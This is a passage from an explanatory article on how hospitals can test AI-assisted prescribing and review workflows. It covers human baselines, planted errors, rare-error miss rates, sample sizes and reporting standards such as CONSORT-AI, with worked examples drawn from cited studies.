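Suppose that physicians who see the AI's recommendation approve 91% of the renewals it recommends, and physicians who do not see it approve 80%. The gap of 11 percentage points would be the effect of showing the recommendation. It could mean that physicians were accepting the AI's errors, or that the AI was sparing patients unnecessary tests. An expert panel with access to the full medical records would have to judge which renewals were right. Its judgments would also show the AI's error rate and the share of those errors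 that physicians catch.

Nolla's pilot could include the same comparison with little extra work, because its reviewers can look at the photographs the AI used. A physician could score the severity of the acne and choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

The independent review that the state has begun could fill part of this gap for Doctronic, depending on how the reviewers work. If they see the AI's recommendation and the physician's approval before judging each case, they would be primed, as Doctronic's physicians were, and could overlook the same errors.

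## How to use a baseline when testing an AI-assisted workflow

Utah's agreement rates don't show what share of an AI system's errors its reviewers miss. The other studies cover related questions, but they differ in who checked for errors, where the errors came from and what the researchers counted.

| Study | Who checked what | Planted or found errors | No-support condition | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
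| English wards (EQUIP) | Pharmacists checked doctors' orders | Found | No comparison arm | Errors recorded per order |
| Students in Australia, by Lyell and colleagues | Students checked a list of medicines | Planted | Yes | Errors missed and safe medicines withheld |
| British GPs, by Goddard | GPs judged software's advice | Wrong advice planted | Yes, the GPs' first answers | Correct prescriptions |
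| Sydney children's hospital | Nurses checked nurses' doses | Found by observers | None, as no software was on trial | Errors in giving doses |
| Singapore, by Ong and colleagues | Pharmacists and a model checked written cases | Planted | Yes | Errors identified, with an acceptable remedy |
| Shanghai, by Liu and colleagues | Pharmacists and a model checked real prescriptions | Found by senior pharmacists | Yes | Inappropriate prescriptions missed |
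| Physicians in Pakistan | Physicians judged a chatbot's diagnostic advice | Wrong advice planted | No | Diagnostic reasoning score |
| Kenyan clinics, by Korom and colleagues | A model checked clinical officers' notes | Found by physicians | Yes | Visits with an error |
| Utah renewals (Doctronic) | Physicians checked an AI system's decisions | Unknown | No | Agreement rate |

These studies' percentages can't be meaningfully ranked or averaged because each is a share of something different. The 8.9% from English wards is a share of all orders, the students' 49% is a share of planted errors, and the 57% from Kenya is a share of visits.

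Miss rates from similar tasks are hard to compare. Unaided pharmacists missed 54% of errors in Singapore and 45% of inappropriate prescriptions in Shanghai, but the Singapore patients had far more medicines, and pharmacists there also had to propose a remedy. Improvements measured in one group don't transfer easily to another. Correct alerts lowered the students' miss rate by 41 percentage points, a reduction that is impossible for clinicians who miss only 20% unaided.

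*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers across healthcare, not just in prescribing, defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of patients' outcomes. A hospital that wants to know how well its own reviewers catch errors therefore has to test them.

### Choosing what to compare the workflow with

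Suppose a hospital is considering a language model that reads each new order and advises the ward pharmacist. The model would replace the hospital's ordinary alerts. The hospital tests it on 1,000 orders, of which 80 are wrong, and gets these invented results:

| | Errors missed, of 80 | Correct orders wrongly changed, of 920 | Wrong orders at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist with no support | 39 | 18 | 57 |
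| Pharmacist with ordinary alerts | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| Pharmacist with the new model | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| New model alone | 16 | 80 | 96 |

Compared with no support, the model reduced missed errors by 44%, from 39 to 22. This comparison isolates the model's effect because the unaided pharmacists had no software to help them. But the hospital already has alerts, and the model prevented only two more misses than the alerts did. A supplier who advertised the 44% reduction would therefore mislead the buyer, even though the figure is accurate.

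The last row shows what the pharmacist contributes. With a pharmacist in charge, six more errors got through than with the model alone, but 60 fewer correct orders were wrongly changed. If the two kinds of error are equally serious, the pharmacist is clearly worth having. The decision would be harder if the six extra misses were overdoses and most of the 60 false corrections were harmless substitutions. The hospital can test the model alone on recorded cases, which takes few resources and puts no patient at risk.

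Ong and colleagues did not compare their model with ordinary alerts. They explain that alert systems vary too much between hospitals to standardise, and that pharmacists' familiarity with the alerts, or automation bias, could have distorted the results. These are fair reasons for a research study to leave out this comparison, but a hospital deciding what to buy knows which alerts it has, and its pharmacists' familiarity with them is part of current practice.

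The American trial by Goh and colleagues shows how much an AI-alone arm can change the interpretation of results. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians had a median diagnostic score of 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Without the AI-alone score, a reader might have concluded that the model had little to offer on these cases. The physicians evidently did not benefit much from the model's ability, though the trial did not establish why. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions.

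### When a reviewer improves on the system

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some idea of when a human reviewer is likely to help. In experiments where people alone did better than the AI alone, people working with the AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI alone did better, people working with it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust advice about it. If so, a pharmacist who is worse than the software at spotting drug interactions may also struggle to tell which of its warnings are wrong.

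The kind of task mattered too. When people chose between set options, the human and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better, though this gain could have been due to chance. Approving or rejecting a prescription is a choice between set options.

In their 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that giving the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance was associated with better results. Only three of the experiments they reviewed did this, and they call the analysis exploratory and say it can't establish cause. A hospital could test the idea by having the model check every order for interactions and dose limits while the pharmacist finds out what the patient actually takes at home.

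People may also need practice with a system before they can use it well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 review for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People working with AI did 0.12 standard deviations better with this feedback, and 0.17 worse without it, than whichever was stronger alone, the people or the AI. Neither difference was clearly distinct from zero.

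The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, though the gain was uncertain. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Still, a one-afternoon test may underestimate how well pharmacists would perform after several months of learning a system's weak points, provided that someone tells them when it was wrong.

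Findings in health care are similar to those in the general reviews. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI usually did better than clinicians alone, but did better than either clinicians or AI alone less often than expected.

Liu and colleagues report that the two Shanghai pharmacists classified 82.6% of prescriptions correctly on their own and the model classified 93.0% correctly. The pharmacists using the model reached 97.2%, more than either alone. The model's mistakes were all false alarms, and each alert came with evidence from the drug's package insert, which probably made false alarms easier to recognise. The pharmacists might have added much less to an equally accurate model that missed errors instead, because no alert would have prompted them to look. A test should therefore record what kinds of mistake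 the system makes as well as how many.

### Running the test

The hospital begins with a set of realistic cases, each with the clinical notes, test results, allergies and home medicines that a ward pharmacist would have. Most orders in these cases are correct. The errors should include some that pharmacists caught and some that were found only in later reviews of records.

A panel of pharmacists and doctors then sets the reference standard, working independently of the supplier and without seeing the model's advice. Even a careful panel can miss errors. In Shanghai, the senior pharmacists had judged three prescriptions appropriate, but changed their minds after the junior pharmacists had flagged them. The panel should therefore re-examine disputed orders at the end, without knowing who disputed them. It should also recheck a random sample of the orders that nobody questioned, since everyone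 may have missed some errors.

Next, the researchers run the model on every case and save its advice, which gives the AI-alone result. The saved advice also shows which errors the model misses, but a good model may miss too few to test the reviewers. The researchers can add failures by deleting a correct warning in some cases and inserting a false one in others, so that they can measure the effects of missing and false warnings separately. They should also separate the results for the model's own failures from those for the added ones, because added failures may be easier to spot.

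Each pharmacist reviews some cases unaided, some with ordinary alerts and some with the model, and never sees the same case twice. A computer randomises the order of the conditions and assigns cases to them at random, so that each case appears about equally often in every condition. The time limit and drug reference are the same in every condition. The limit should be close to the time pharmacists have per case on a normal working day, because allowing 12 minutes could set a baseline that nobody on a busy ward would reach.

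The weakness of this arrangement, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their own study, is that what pharmacists learn from the model may help them later when they work unaided. That would make the model's benefit look smaller. The hospital can avoid this by keeping each pharmacist in one condition, but it will then need more pharmacists.

The analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, even pharmacists who ignored the model. At Penda Health, clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits, according to Korom and colleagues. If researchers had counted only those visits, they would have measured the effect on willing users, which may differ from the effect of giving the tool to everyone.

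Finally, the hospital reports misses and false corrections separately for each condition and level of severity. It also splits the results obtained with the model by whether the model's advice was right, wrong or missing. The hospital should decide before the test which results would rule out the model. A rise in missed tenfold overdoses might be enough, even if total errors fell.

If the AI system drafts prescriptions, one group of clinicians writes prescriptions from the case notes and another edits the AI's drafts. The panel then judges the finished prescriptions without knowing which group produced them. This shows whether the workflow is better than ordinary prescribing. To find out whether the workflow is safe because of the clinicians' review, the hospital also has to count the errors in the drafts before and after editing.

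### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In the Australian experiment, each list had three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous. On the English wards in EQUIP, pharmacists recorded a serious or potentially lethal error in about one order in 155. This difference matters because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on 14 radiologists who read screening mammograms at an American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 test cases, 50 of them with cancer, into the radiologists' normal work. Cancer was still present in only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

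| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the cancers during normal work, but all six readers found seven of those 15 in the laboratory, so the signs of those seven were visible. The drop in false alarms was not statistically significant.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real, but they may also have been busier or more distracted there. A laboratory version of the clinic test would have needed thousands of healthy mammograms.

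Extra misses may occur because people become less able to tell a target from a harmless item, or because they demand stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets apart did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. The average shift may be overestimated, because small studies reported the most extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

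A higher threshold should produce fewer false alarms and more misses. In the mammography study, it seems to explain only part of the increase in misses. If the radiologists' ability had stayed the same and their false alarms had fallen from 27% to 20%, a standard calculation predicts a miss rate of about 17%, but they missed 30%. The rest could be due to less thorough searching, other differences between the clinic and the laboratory, or chance, since there were only 50 cancers.

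The pooled experiments used medical images, simulated luggage, objects, shapes and letters, not prescriptions, which require a pharmacist to reason about a patient. But a pharmacist also has to decide how much doubt justifies a call to the doctor, and may set that threshold higher after a hundred correct orders in a row. Experiments in which errors are common may therefore underestimate misses and overestimate false corrections.

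Misses rose two and a half times in the mammography result. If rarity reduced detection of prescribing errors by the same amount on the statistical scale these researchers use, the 49% miss rate would rise to about 73%. The scale is needed because multiplying 49% by two and a half gives more than 100%. The 73% figure only illustrates how large the problem could be.

The benefit of an AI system can also depend on how rare errors are. As the system improves, its failures become rarer, and reviewers may get worse at finding them. If 5% of orders are wrong and the system flags 90% of the errors, only one order in 200 contains an unflagged error. When errors are rare, most alerts may also be false, as Liu and colleagues calculated for their model.

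Feedback may help people learn when to trust an AI system, but Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result after every case made them require even more evidence before deciding that a rare target was present. When targets are rare, people are constantly told that nothing was wrong. The safest choice is to give reviewers in a test the same feedback they would get at work.

A hospital can get closer to real conditions by mixing a few test prescriptions into pharmacists' normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. They suggest the method could become a regular quality check. The test patients must be fictional, and the software must stop their prescriptions from reaching the dispensary. Pharmacists should agree to the programme beforehand but not know which cases are tests.

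Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring performance than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to simulated screening did not increase cancer detection compared with having two people read each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes people's tendency to miss rare targets more often as hard to reduce.

### How many judgements the test needs

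Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 49% to 40%. The formula used for the Kenyan trial gives the number of planted errors that clinicians have to judge in each arm, if every judgement is independent:

*7.84 × [(0.49 × 0.51) + (0.40 × 0.60)] ÷ 0.09² ≈ 470*

When clinicians judge several errors each, the hospital has to multiply this number by a design effect, as the planners of that trial did. If each clinician judges *m* errors and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is *ρ*:

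*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

The next table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and that each clinician works in only one arm. A real trial would need a pilot to estimate the correlation.

| Errors judged by each clinician | Clinicians per arm | Judgements per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 470 | About 470 |
| 10 | About 90 | About 900 |
| 20 | About 69 | About 1,370 |
| 50 | About 56 | About 2,800 |

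Each extra case per clinician helps less than the one before. With this correlation, the hospital would need at least 47 clinicians per arm, no matter how many cases each reviewed.

A test needs fewer clinicians if each one works in every condition, because the comparison no longer depends on which group got the more careful people. Pairing results by case can help in a similar way. In the Shanghai study, pharmacists judged 178 of the 213 prescriptions either correctly both with and without the model or incorrectly both times. The statistical test used the other 35, of which they judged 33 correctly only with the model and two only without it.

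The test also needs many different errors. If 500 pharmacists judged the same nine errors, the hospital would know precisely how pharmacists handle those nine, but not how they handle other errors.

The test must be far larger if errors are as rare as they are in practice. If 5% of orders are wrong, each arm needs 9,400 orders to include 470 errors, which takes about 157 hours at one minute per order. If only one order in 155 is wrong, each arm needs about 73,000 orders and more than 1,200 hours, even before accounting for the design effect. A practical compromise is to compare the arms in an experiment with more errors than usual, then plant a smaller number of errors in routine work to see how far the miss rate rises.

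The sample size for false corrections needs a separate calculation. The false-correction rate was 7.4% among students with no support and 5.3% among those with correct alerts. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 2,100 correct orders per arm. The 9,400 orders would contain more than enough, unless clinicians' judgements were strongly correlated.

### What to report about the clinicians and the AI

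A baseline is hard to interpret if readers don't know who was tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for researchers to report how many people were in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Researchers who have no human baseline must explain why. These requirements would suit prescribing studies just as well, since access to a drug reference or an extra ten minutes could change the miss rate considerably.

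*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* summarises medicine's own guidelines for AI studies. DECIDE-AI covers early use with real patients, including safety and human factors. SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of trial results.

Trial reports often leave out details that the CONSORT-AI guideline asks for. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports of randomised trials against the guideline. Only 23% fully reported which version of the AI was used, and 36.5% fully reported the AI's errors or explained why nobody had analysed them. None fully described how the researchers handled poor or missing input data, such as an incomplete medicines list. The standard was strict, because a report counted as fully covering an item only if it answered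 every question Ko and colleagues asked about it.

A baseline test applies only to the version of the AI system that was tested. If the supplier updates the model, its errors may change, so the hospital should test reviewers with it again. The hospital can keep using the unaided baseline for longer, provided the cases and the kind of staff remain similar.

A prescribing trial should report what share of the AI system's errors its users caught, in addition to everything CONSORT-AI requires. CONSORT-AI's AI-specific items cover the system's errors and how its output contributed to decisions, but none covers the share of errors caught.

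### Weak baselines and imaginary clinicians

A supplier can make a mediocre AI system look good by comparing it with people who had little chance to do well. Suppose a system misses 35% of errors, and the supplier points out that humans miss 49%, a figure that comes from medical students working on planted errors. If the hospital's own pharmacists miss 25% of the same errors with their ordinary alerts, the system is worse than the hospital's current process.

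Researchers have met this problem in other fields. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language models had surpassed people on language tests, and found that many of the comparisons were unfair to the humans. It warned that, without better tests, nobody could claim that humans were still ahead either. The models of that time are out of date, but the reasoning still applies. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes common pitfalls in designing the human side of such comparisons.

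The opposite mistake is to compare an AI system with a clinician who reads the whole record, remembers every drug interaction and is never in a hurry. Suppose current practice leaves 50 wrong orders in every 1,000 and an AI-assisted workflow leaves 30. Each of those 30 may be a real danger, but rejecting the workflow because of them would mean accepting 20 more wrong orders in every 1,000.

A hospital need not accept every system that beats a fair baseline. The 30 remaining errors could be more serious than the 50 they replace, or fall mainly on patients with kidney disease. A model may also repeat the same mistake for every similar patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas clinicians' mistakes are more likely to vary. A critic who raises these objections should be able to say which errors to count, so that the hospital can compare how often they occur with and without the model.
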